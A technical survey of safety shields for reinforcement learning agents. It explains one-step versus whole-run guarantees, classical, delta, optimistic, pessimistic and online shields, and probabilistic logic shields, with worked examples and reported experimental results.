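# Safety guarantees over whole action sequences for neurosymbolic reinforcement learning agents

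## What it means to guarantee a whole sequence of actions

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error but must avoid certain outcomes, both while they learn and once they are in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent driving a car. The agent detects a green traffic light some way ahead and accelerates, which is safe at that moment because the light is green and the road is clear. Then the light turns red, and the car is now too fast and too close to stop. Checking only the immediate effects of each action does not prevent this, because every action passes the check until no good action is left.

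A one-step guarantee covers only the safety of the next action, while a sequential guarantee covers the safety of a whole run, whether the run has a fixed number of steps or never ends. The number of future steps a guarantee covers is called its horizon. Whether an agent can have a sequential guarantee depends a good deal on how much it knows about its environment, and also on what counts as a guarantee.

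### The agent, its model and its rules

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the driving agent, a state might hold the distance to the light, the car's speed and the light's colour. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state and is often a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

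That objective does not include safety. A designer can give collisions a large negative reward, but the agent then learns about collisions by having them. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, even a trained agent that acts on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to always avoid unsafe actions.

Researchers therefore use a separate safety specification, a formal statement of what must not happen. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. "The water in the tank never falls below one litre" qualifies, as does "once open, the valve stays open for at least three seconds", which concerns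 several steps at once. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" does not, since a drone that has not arrived yet may still do so. Engineers often write such specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds operators like G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. Software can translate these formulas into small automata that track whether a run has broken the rule.

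A neurosymbolic agent combines a neural network with symbols and rules of this kind. The car's camera produces pixels, while the rules refer to red lights and pedestrians. A neural predicate connects the two. It is a neural network that outputs the probability that a symbolic fact is true, such as 0.97 for "the light is red". A probabilistic logic program is a set of logical rules over facts that are true with stated probabilities. It can combine the neural predicates' outputs with a rule like "driving on at a red light is unsafe" to compute the probability that a given action is safe.

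Such an agent rarely knows its full situation. Part of the current state may be hidden, as when a parked lorry blocks all of the car's sensors from detecting a pedestrian. Perception may be unreliable, as when the network misreads a traffic light in plain view. Or the agent may know exactly where it is but not know the dynamics, such as how far the car slides when it brakes on a wet road. A method that handles one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state labelled "collision", but cannot ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly.

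### Why reliable single steps can make an unreliable run

Suppose a one-step method keeps each step of a run safe with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. A run of n steps is then safe with probability 0.99 to the power n, which is about 0.37 for 100 steps. With 0.999 per step, the probability for 100 steps rises to about 0.90, and reaching 0.99 requires about 0.9999 per step. An agent that chooses ten actions a second takes 100 steps in only ten seconds.

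That calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Ascari and colleagues also multiply per-step probabilities, under the stated assumption that safety events at different steps are independent once the states and actions of the run are fixed. Real failures may well cluster. If the agent misreads lights only in fog, most runs contain no error and a few contain many. Even without independence, the probability that a run contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps in it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this bound to relate different kinds of safety constraint. In the illustration, a risk of 0.001 at each of 100 steps gives a run risk of at most 0.1, close to the figure under independence. A risk of 0.01 per step gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative. The true run risk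 could then be anywhere from 0.01, if all failures fall in the same runs, to 1, if each run contains exactly one.

The car at the traffic light has a different problem. Accelerating is harmless for the next step, so even a perfect one-step check would allow it, and the car could still end up in an unsafe situation. The check therefore has to cover later steps too.

### A shield computed on a small grid

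A shield is a component that blocks, replaces or reweights a policy's actions to enforce a safety specification. Shielding began in work on reactive systems (software that responds continuously to inputs), and Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning. In the classical version, the designer supplies the specification and a model of what the environment can do. Before training starts, an algorithm uses them to compute the states from which the agent can avoid danger forever.

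The traffic light example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the state consists of the number of free cells between the car and the stop line, the car's speed (0 to 3 cells per step) and the colour of the light. The light can change only between steps. In each step the agent lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. The specification forbids crossing the line on red.

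With the light red, the first round marks the states where the car crosses the line in the current step even if it brakes. Braking from speed 3 only reduces the speed to 2, so the car still moves two cells and crosses the line if it has no free cell or only one. Braking from speed 2 still moves the car one cell, so it crosses if no cell is free. The second round marks every state where each action either takes the car over the line or could lead to a state that is already marked. This adds only the state with speed 3 and two free cells. Braking there brings the car right up to the line at speed 2, and if the light is still red, the next step takes it across. A third round adds no states, so the calculation stops.

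| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | dangerous (round 1) | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | dangerous (round 1) | dangerous (round 1) | dangerous (round 2) | safe |

Now put the car at speed 2 with five free cells and a green light. If it accelerates, it ends the step at speed 3 with two free cells. It has crossed nothing, and a one-step check lets the action through. The shield blocks it, because the light may be red in the next step and the car would then be in a dangerous state. Holding speed 2 leaves three free cells, so the agent may do that, or brake. (On green the shield also permits any action that carries the car over the line within the same step. Without that exception the car would wait at the line for good.)

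Könighofer and colleagues' general algorithm treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, in which the environment can always make the worst move available. A state is dangerous if the environment can force the run from there into an unsafe state whatever the agent does. The remaining states form the winning region. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states, adding states in rounds as above until a round adds none, and takes time linear in the size of the model. In their own grid example, a drone delivers a parcel among buildings in a southwest wind. In one cell next to a building, the drone can fly north or east, but either way the wind may push it into the wall, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone hasn't hit anything yet.

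Alshiekh and colleagues give a less obvious example, a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow can reach two litres per second, and the valve must keep any new setting for three seconds. The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add six litres. This limit is not in the specification; the algorithm derived it from the valve rule and the tank model by solving a game with 602 states.

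### Why the local check covers an endless run

At run time, a classical shield looks only at the current state and permits only the actions that lead to a safe state however the environment responds. Induction shows that this is enough to keep a run safe forever. Let W be the set of safe states. W contains no unsafe states, and every state in W has at least one action that keeps the run in W, because the backward calculation would otherwise have removed that state. The shield permits only such actions, so a run that starts in W is still in W after one step and, by the same argument, after any number of steps. W is therefore an invariant set for any policy that runs under the shield. In terms of the earlier calculation, each step is now safe with probability exactly 1, so the whole sequence is also safe with probability 1, whatever its length.

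The shield is also permissive, meaning that it leaves safe behaviour unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything the agent has observed so far, taking that action would create a non-zero probability of a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield cannot combine safety and permissiveness in this way once the specification tolerates a small probability of failure.

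All of this holds only within the model. The model need not be detailed, and for an absolute guarantee it needs no probabilities. Designers keep it small by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. (Könighofer and colleagues say the best methods can handle billions of states, and think that real applications may need far more.) But the model must allow for everything that the real environment can do. If the car can skid and the model doesn't include skidding, the proof does not cover skids. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their game by counting any run in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the agent, so the guarantee no longer applies once that happens.

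The shield also needs correct symbols as input, which matters more for a neurosymbolic agent than for most. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The learning agent received only images of the screen, but the experimenters computed the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal state. The shielded agent never broke the rules, but the test did not include the difficulty of reading an oxygen gauge from pixels. The same method would not work for a car on a real road, because there is no simulator state to read.

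### Blocking before the choice, correcting after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues called "preemptive", the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. This amounts to training the agent in a new MDP without the unsafe actions. In post-shielding, which they called "post-posed", the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

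Pre-shielding and post-shielding are equivalent with respect to the safety specification, but they affect learning differently. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. Several common algorithms have such a version, including proximal policy optimization, a standard method for training neural policies. Post-shielding works with any agent, even one that is already trained and has a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, when the shield replaces the agent's action, the designer must decide how to assign the reward. The designer can punish the agent for its original choice or credit that choice with the reward the substitute earned. With the second option, the agent may learn a policy full of unsafe choices that the shield corrects. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that under both schemes the shield has to stay on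 after training.

In their experiments, a shield often helped the agent learn. They tested a robot on grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 cells, with walls, bombs and a moving opponent, and a simulated car driving round a block. Each of these shields took two seconds or less to compute. On the grids, only unshielded agents collected penalties for breaking the rules. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Könighofer and colleagues report the same pattern for a drone that must avoid a second drone, modelled in the shield as actively trying to collide with it. They also warn that shielding can hinder learning, because an agent that never meets unsafe states may generalise less well and a strict shield may keep it from finding the best route.

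These are small simulated worlds, and practice has not moved very far beyond them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) attributes the small number of shielding applications in reinforcement learning research to missing software and the expertise needed for modelling. The paper's library, TempestPy, connects shield computation to the usual training tools, but someone still has to write the model for each new problem.

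### The forms a guarantee can take

"Guaranteed safe" can mean different things. In the strictest sense, described above, the agent never reaches an unsafe state under any behaviour of the environment that the model allows. A classical shield provides this guarantee from the first step of training because it is computed before training begins. The drawback is that the shield must guard against improbable accidents as strictly as likely ones. If brake failure is possible at any moment in the model, a moving car may have no safe action.

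A weaker guarantee is that the probability of the agent ever entering an unsafe state during a run of H steps is at most p. Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint. The bound applies only to those H steps. Könighofer and colleagues note that an event with even a tiny probability at every moment will happen with probability one given enough time, so designers often pick a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

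A similar but different constraint, one of the most popular in safe reinforcement learning, limits the expected total of some safety cost over a run. Suppose the cost is the number of unsafe steps. A policy that makes one unsafe step in every run has an expected cost of 1, and so does a policy that makes ten unsafe steps in every tenth run and none in the rest. Every run is unsafe with the first policy, but only one in ten is with the second. An expected-cost limit well below 1 does bound the run risk, by the inequality that Wachi and colleagues use, but a limit of 5 unsafe steps does not. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint limits an expectation and does not ensure that each run stays within the limit.

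Both kinds of limit require knowing the relevant probabilities. When the agent or its designer has to learn them from samples, the sample may be unrepresentative, so the guarantee also needs a statistical confidence level. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier data about the environment to compute a range for each unknown transition probability that contains the true value with a chosen confidence. It then builds a shield that keeps the risk below p for every combination of values in those ranges. With confidence of, say, 95 percent, the probability of a violation is then at most p, during learning and afterwards. The limit p concerns what happens in a run, and the confidence level concerns whether the data were representative. If they were not, p may be wrong for every run that follows. The paper also shows that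 a shield based only on the best single estimate of each probability can violate the safety limit.

The probability that a guarantee holds can also fall over the course of training. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use no shield. They change the policy in small updates, each chosen so that an estimated safety constraint, which can be a joint chance constraint, continues to hold. If each update has a probability δ of going wrong through sampling error, their guarantee covers K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ. For example, 95 percent confidence over 1,000 updates requires δ = 0.00005. The number of trial runs their theorem requires at each update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.00005 raises it by a factor of at most about 2.6. The guarantee is still approximate. Even a policy that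 starts out safe may exceed the limit by a margin, which shrinks with more runs and less biased estimates, unless the designer tightens the limit in advance by the same amount. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues add that their experiments on real robots did not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

Methods at the far end estimate the safety of a run without bounding the estimate's error. Ascari and colleagues train a neural network to predict the probability that a behaviour of several actions stays safe until it ends. They prove that the exact probability, as they define it, is the unique solution of a recursive equation. The proof does not cover the network's approximation, so the true probability could be 0.7 when the network outputs 0.98.

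## Keeping the total risk of a run below a limit

If an absolute guarantee would forbid almost every action, a designer may accept a small total risk, for example a probability of at most 0.05 that a drone crashes at any point during a delivery. A shield for such a specification should keep the failure probability of the whole run within the limit whatever policy the agent follows, and it should not interfere with any policy that already meets the limit. A classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues determine how much of this is possible when the limit is above zero.

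### Delta-shields and risks that add up

The delta-shield, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) defines, compares each action with the safest one available. The comparison needs two numbers, both of which software can compute from a model of the environment. The minimum risk m(s) is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s. The risk of an action, r(s, a), is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible:

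r(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Heck and colleagues' version of the shield allows action a in state s if δ · r(s, a) ≤ m(s), where r(s, a) is the action's risk, m(s) is the minimum risk of any action in that state, and the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. Setting δ = 1 allows only the safest actions, δ = 0.5 allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk, and δ = 0 allows all actions.

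Heck and colleagues use a chain of three states to show what goes wrong. In the first two states, the agent can take a careful action, which always leads to the next state, or a risky one, which causes an accident with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. In the third state, an accident happens with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The minimum risk is therefore 0.1 in every state. One risky action raises the total risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and two raise it to 0.271. If the limit is 0.2, the agent can take one risky action but not two.

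No value of δ produces that result, because the shield treats the two states alike: in both, the risky action has a risk of 0.19 against a minimum of 0.1. If δ is below about 0.53, the shield allows both risky actions and the run exceeds the limit. If δ is higher, it blocks both, although allowing one would have kept the run within the limit. This happens because the shield keeps no record of the risk already taken, so the allowance starts afresh in every state. Under a delta-shield with δ = 0.5, a chain with ten such choices instead of two would have a total risk of about 0.69.

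Heck and colleagues prove that for any δ and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP where the delta-shield permits a single action that exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the safest action in their construction has a risk of 0.1, and the shield also permits an action with a risk of about 0.14 because that is less than double the minimum. The delta-shield can also be too strict. Where the minimum risk is zero, it blocks every action with any risk (unless δ is 0), as a classical shield would. An additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the minimum risk instead of their ratio, is more flexible in that case but does not guarantee a limit on the total risk of a run either.

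### Why no shield can do both jobs

A shield that kept a record of earlier risks would solve the problem in the chain. Heck and colleagues therefore define a shield broadly, as any function that takes the history of the run and the agent's current choice and returns the choice to execute. A choice can be a probability distribution over actions, since many learned policies randomise. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always do both jobs, even with the full history.

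A small example is enough for the proof. The agent first lands at random in a left state or a right state, each with probability 0.5. Each state has a safe action and a risky action that always leads to failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. An agent that takes the risky action in only one of the two states fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always fails.

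Suppose a shield never interferes with a safe policy. It must then allow the risky action on the left, because blocking it would interfere with a policy that takes the risk there but plays safe on the right. For the same reason, it must allow the risky action on the right. But on each side, a policy that takes both risks produces the same history and choice as one of these safe policies. The shield therefore never interferes with it, and it fails with probability 1.

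Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The difficulty disappears at a limit of 0, because a risky action on either side is then unacceptable whatever the agent would do on the other.

Memory does not help here because the two risks lie on different branches, and a run visits only one. In the chain, both risks lie on the same path, so the history contains the first by the time the agent proposes the second. The theorem also applies only when the shield cannot inspect the whole policy. A program with access to the whole policy could calculate its total risk, but would have to recalculate it whenever training changed the policy.

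### Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about other branches

A shield receives only one of the branches a run could have taken, so it has to rely on an assumption about how the agent acts on the others. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on those other branches, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible.

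The optimistic shield keeps a running total that Heck and colleagues call incurred risk. At each step, it subtracts the minimum risk of the current state from the risk of the agent's choice, multiplies the difference by the probability of the path so far, and adds the result to the total. The budget for this total is the risk limit minus the minimum risk at the start. The shield allows the agent's choice if the total stays within the budget, and otherwise replaces it with the safest actions.

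In the three-state chain with a limit of 0.2, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in the first state to choose between the risky and the careful action. The risk of that choice is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. This is within the budget, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.

The pessimistic shield measures incurred safety, which is how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous possible policy. It works like incurred risk but with maximum risks instead of minimum risks. The most dangerous policy in the chain has a total risk of 0.271, so the agent must accumulate 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 of safety before the shield permits risky choices. If the agent tosses the coin and then always behaves dangerously, its risk is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety of the coin toss is therefore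 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405, which is less than 0.071, so the shield blocks the toss.

The table applies the definitions to five plans in this chain. The limit is 0.2, and "unchanged" means the shield does not interfere with the plan.

| Plan for the first and second states | Total risk without a shield | Delta-shield, δ = 0.5 | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 0.1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
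| Careful, risky | 0.19 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Risky, careful | 0.19 | unchanged | unchanged | changed |
| Coin toss, risky | 0.2305 | unchanged | unchanged | changed |
| Risky, risky | 0.271 | unchanged | changed | changed |

The optimistic shield stops the last plan, but it doesn't stop the plan that chooses the first action by coin toss and then takes the risky action, which also exceeds the limit. When the agent proposes the risky action in the second state, the incurred risk rises to 0.0855 if the coin selected the risky action first and to 0.09 if it selected the careful one. Both figures are below the limit of 0.1, so the shield allows the action. However, each figure leaves out the risk that the agent takes on the other branch, and the combined risk of the two branches exceeds the limit.

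Heck and colleagues prove that the two shields behave this way in general. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along the current path are consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield keeps every run within the limit, for any policy and without a fixed horizon. However, it interferes whenever the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy, which is most of the time. In the left-right example, it permits no risky action.

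### Deciding in advance where the agent may take risks

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. In the left-right example, a shield could permit the risky action on the left and always block it on the right. The worst policy under that shield fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit. Permitting the risky action only on the right would be just as safe, and so would permitting it with probability at most 0.3 on the left and at most 0.7 on the right. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, meaning that they are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted any further policy. At least one saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet. There are usually many, and each permits some safe policies that others block, so someone has to choose among them.

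Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to make that choice. Their offline method starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past choices, each with the history that led to it. For each entry, it calculates how dangerous the worst policy would be if the shield also permitted this choice, and adds the choice only if the result stays within the limit. In the left-right example, the method accepts whichever risky action comes first in the log and rejects the other. The shield is safe at every stage, and with more data it converges towards a saturated one.

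The online version needs no log. In the first episode it permits only the safest actions, and after each episode it tries to add the choices the agent proposed. The shield can therefore permit a risky choice only after the agent has proposed it in an earlier episode and been blocked.

Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield at every step breaks the guarantee, although it would let an acceptable choice through at once. Take the agent that always chooses the risky action. If chance leads to the left, the shield has not yet permitted any risk, so it can add this choice and let it through. The same happens if chance leads to the right, so the agent fails either way. Each version of the shield is safe by itself, but chance determines which version is used, and no single safe shield permits everything the versions permit together. Updating only between episodes avoids this because the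 shield is fixed before chance picks a side. If it added the risky action on the left after an earlier episode, it blocks the one on the right throughout the next, and the failure probability is at most 0.5.

This guarantee holds from the first episode and for any policy, so it covers an agent that is still learning. However, it applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 0.05 and 20,000 training episodes, for example, up to 1,000 episodes could be expected to end in failure without violating the guarantee. That many failures may be acceptable for a simulated drone, but not for a real one.

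### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models with between 15 and about 87,000 states. One is a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with a slippery floor and a pit. Two are drone deliveries on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells, with obstacles and a zone where the drone can hit other drones. The fourth is a power management problem in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. For each model, they combined three limits with three agents: a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent that learned with rewards favouring safe choices, and an agent that acts at random. They measured the probability of failure and the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed during the first 50 steps. They calculated these values exactly for most shields, but estimated them for the optimistic and online shields from three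 sets of a million simulated steps.

The table gives some of the results. Each cell shows the probability of failure, followed by the share of choices that the shield allowed.

| Model and agent | Limit | No shield | Classical | Additive delta-shield | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% |
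| Small drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| Large drone grid, random | 0.05 | about 1 | 0; 76% | 0.101; 76% | 0.042; 76% |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% |

The additive delta-shield often behaved either like a classical shield or like no shield. In the power management problem it never interfered with any agent, even though the greedy agent's failure probability was almost ten times the limit of 0.05. The online shield stayed within the limit and in most cases allowed more than the classical shield. In the last row, however, a delta-shield also stayed within the limit and interfered less than the online shield, although nothing guaranteed that result in advance.

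The optimistic shield did poorly. With a limit of 0.05, the random agent in the corridor still failed about 73 percent of the time, almost the same as without a shield. This fits the way incurred risk works, because a random agent spreads its runs over many paths, and each path has such a small probability that it uses little of the allowed risk. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one on every model. The effect of memory depended on the problem. For the greedy agent in the corridor with a limit of 0.1, an offline shield that used the full history allowed 20 percent of choices, while one that used only the current state allowed 2 percent. In the power management problem, however, the shield without memory was often at least as permissive.

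The shields' computing demands were manageable at this scale. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second on every model, while the classical shield handled at least 2,200, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. Longer episodes slow the online shield down, to around 300 decisions per second on the small drone grid with 200 steps per episode. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data. However, the agents in these tests were not learning while they ran under the shields. A learning agent keeps proposing new choices, and the online shield usually has to block a risky one at least once, so the shield would probably interfere more than the table indicates.

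### Agents that allocate their own risk

The impossibility theorem applies to a shield that does not know what the agent would do on other branches. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by making the agent commit to this in advance. The method gives each state a "safety level" that caps the probability of failure from there on. The run starts with the level equal to the limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a level to every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level. No level may be lower than the minimum risk of its state, and an unsafe state always has level 1.

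In the three-state chain, the agent starts at a level equal to the limit, 0.2. If it takes the risky action, the possible accident uses up 0.1 × 1 of that level. The second state can then have a level of at most about 0.11, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.2. Another risky action there would need a level of 0.19, so the shield blocks it, although the agent could still randomise and take the risky action with a probability of about 0.12. If the agent is careful at first, it can pass on the full 0.2 and take a risk later. In the left-right example, the agent can assign level 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. Every policy that meets the limit corresponds to some allocation, but the policy that takes both risks would need a starting level of 1.

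The average level cannot rise from one step to the next, whatever the agent does. If a run counts as over once it reaches an unsafe state, the probability of having failed by any step n cannot exceed the starting level, so the limit covers runs of any length. It also holds throughout training, for each episode separately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an optimal policy within the shielded environment is optimal among all policies that meet the limit, provided the calculation uses the exact minimum risks. In practice, the calculation uses upper bounds on these risks, and the result approaches the optimum as the bounds tighten, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. Upper bounds are needed because underestimates would make states look safer than they are. The standard algorithm, value iteration, gives underestimates if stopped early because it approaches the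 minimum risk from below.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the agent now supplies information that an ordinary shield does not get. But the agent has to learn a harder task, with the safety level as an extra input and the allocation as an extra output. An existing policy that does not use safety levels does not fit this scheme.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO) in six small environments, including a video buffer, grids with bombs or lava, and a simplified Pacman with one ghost. They set risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. For Pacman, they left the coins out of the safety model, which still had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limit during and after training in all six environments, and in the four grid environments their rewards were at or near the maximum of 1. PPO-Lagrangian and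 constrained policy optimization, two common methods that adjust the training objective or the policy updates, also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned good rewards in every environment. Compared with unshielded learning, the shield slowed training slightly in most environments and considerably in the two with lava, where the shortest route was too dangerous and the agent had to find a detour.

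### Thresholds in practical tools, and the model behind them

Available software tends to check actions one at a time. TempestPy, the library by Pranger and Könighofer, works much like a delta-shield but compares the risk r(s, a) with a fixed threshold instead of with the risk of the safest action. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one. The designer can limit how many future steps the calculation covers. The paper's sample code uses a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05.

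Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold. This is true for the risk of a single action, which they define by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but not for the risk of the whole run. In the three-state chain with a threshold of 0.2, each risky action has a risk of 0.19 and passes the check, but the total risk of the run is 0.271. A threshold of zero, however, gives the absolute guarantee of a classical shield.

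Their two experiments cover both cases. In the first, an agent crosses a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, where it slips north or south with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times, while the unshielded agent kept falling throughout training. In the second, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned the task and avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the opponent reliably. All results are averages over five training runs.

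The library generates the safety model automatically for grid worlds of this kind, so the model matches the simulation. The model has to be small because TempestPy currently lists every state individually. The other methods also need a model. Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the MDP, though they expect their framework to extend to models of only the safety-relevant part. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume the transition probabilities of that part are known, which they call a strong assumption. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where the MDP has to be learned.

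Even a small error in the model's probabilities can push a run's total risk over its limit. Suppose the risky action in the chain causes an accident with probability 0.15, but the model puts it at 0.1. A single risky action brings the total risk to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235. A shield that uses the model's figure calculates 0.19 and allows the action, so the run exceeds its limit of 0.2.

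## Probabilistic logic shields: rules applied to uncertain perception, one step ahead

The shields described so far need a symbolic state and a model of how actions change it, and a car on a real road may have neither. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) combines neural predicates with a probabilistic logic program, so its shield can work from uncertain perception and needs only rules about safety, not the full MDP. However, the rules usually cover only the next action, and the shield makes dangerous actions less likely without ruling them out.

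### From a camera image to the safety of an action

Yang and colleagues write the rules in ProbLog, a language for probabilistic logic programs. In the paper's driving example, the neural predicates output a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle in front of the car, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. One rule sets the probability of a crash at 0.9 if the car accelerates with an obstacle in front. Another defines "safe" as the absence of a crash.

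To find the probability of "safe", ProbLog in principle goes through every combination of true and false facts. It treats the facts as independent, so the probability of each combination is a product. It then adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which the rules imply "safe". For acceleration the result is easy to check by hand, because the car crashes only if the obstacle is there and the 0.9 chance of a crash comes up:

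P(safe | accelerate) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

Someone has to supply the 0.9 in the crash rule, which is a small piece of knowledge about dynamics. The shield also assumes that the camera's readings are independent, so if fog affects them all at once, the designer has to add rules that express the connection.

### Reweighting the policy

The shield first computes how safe the current policy is in state s, by averaging over the actions it might take:

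P_π(safe | s) = Σ P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s), summed over all actions a.

It then multiplies the probability of each action by that action's safety and divides by the average:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

The new policy π⁺ is the old one conditioned on the next step being safe. This makes actions that are safer than average more likely and the others less likely. In the driving example, the original policy accelerates with probability 0.5 and divides the rest among doing nothing, braking, steering left and steering right. Assume for simplicity that those four actions carry no risk, while accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. The average safety is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.64, and the shielded policy accelerates with probability (0.5 × 0.28) / 0.64, or about 0.22.

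A classical shield needs a yes or a no for each fact, so it would round a 0.8 probability of an obstacle up to "obstacle" and block acceleration completely. At 0.3, it would allow acceleration without restriction, whereas the probabilistic version would give acceleration a safety of 0.73 and make it somewhat less likely. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the formula removes the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, just as a classical pre-shield does.

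### Training through the shield

Yang and colleagues train the policy with a policy gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected reward. To choose each adjustment, the method needs the derivative of the action probabilities with respect to the weights. Software can compile a ProbLog program into a differentiable circuit of additions and multiplications, so the training algorithm can compute how each weight affects the shielded policy and improve that policy directly.

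This is harder with a shield that rejects actions. The agent draws actions from its original policy until the shield accepts one, and the usual update then treats the accepted action as if the policy had chosen it without the shield. Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch can keep the agent from finding the best policy even if the shield's information is perfect. Their method, probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), avoids this mismatch. It also computes the safety of every available action at every step, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

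The reward gradient is not enough by itself, because π⁺ still takes dangerous actions sometimes, and training would reinforce any that happened to pay off. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss:

L = −log P_π⁺(safe | s).

The loss is zero if the shielded policy is certain to be safe, and it grows without limit as the policy's safety approaches zero. A coefficient α weights this loss relative to the reward. The loss discourages unsafe policies but does not block any actions.

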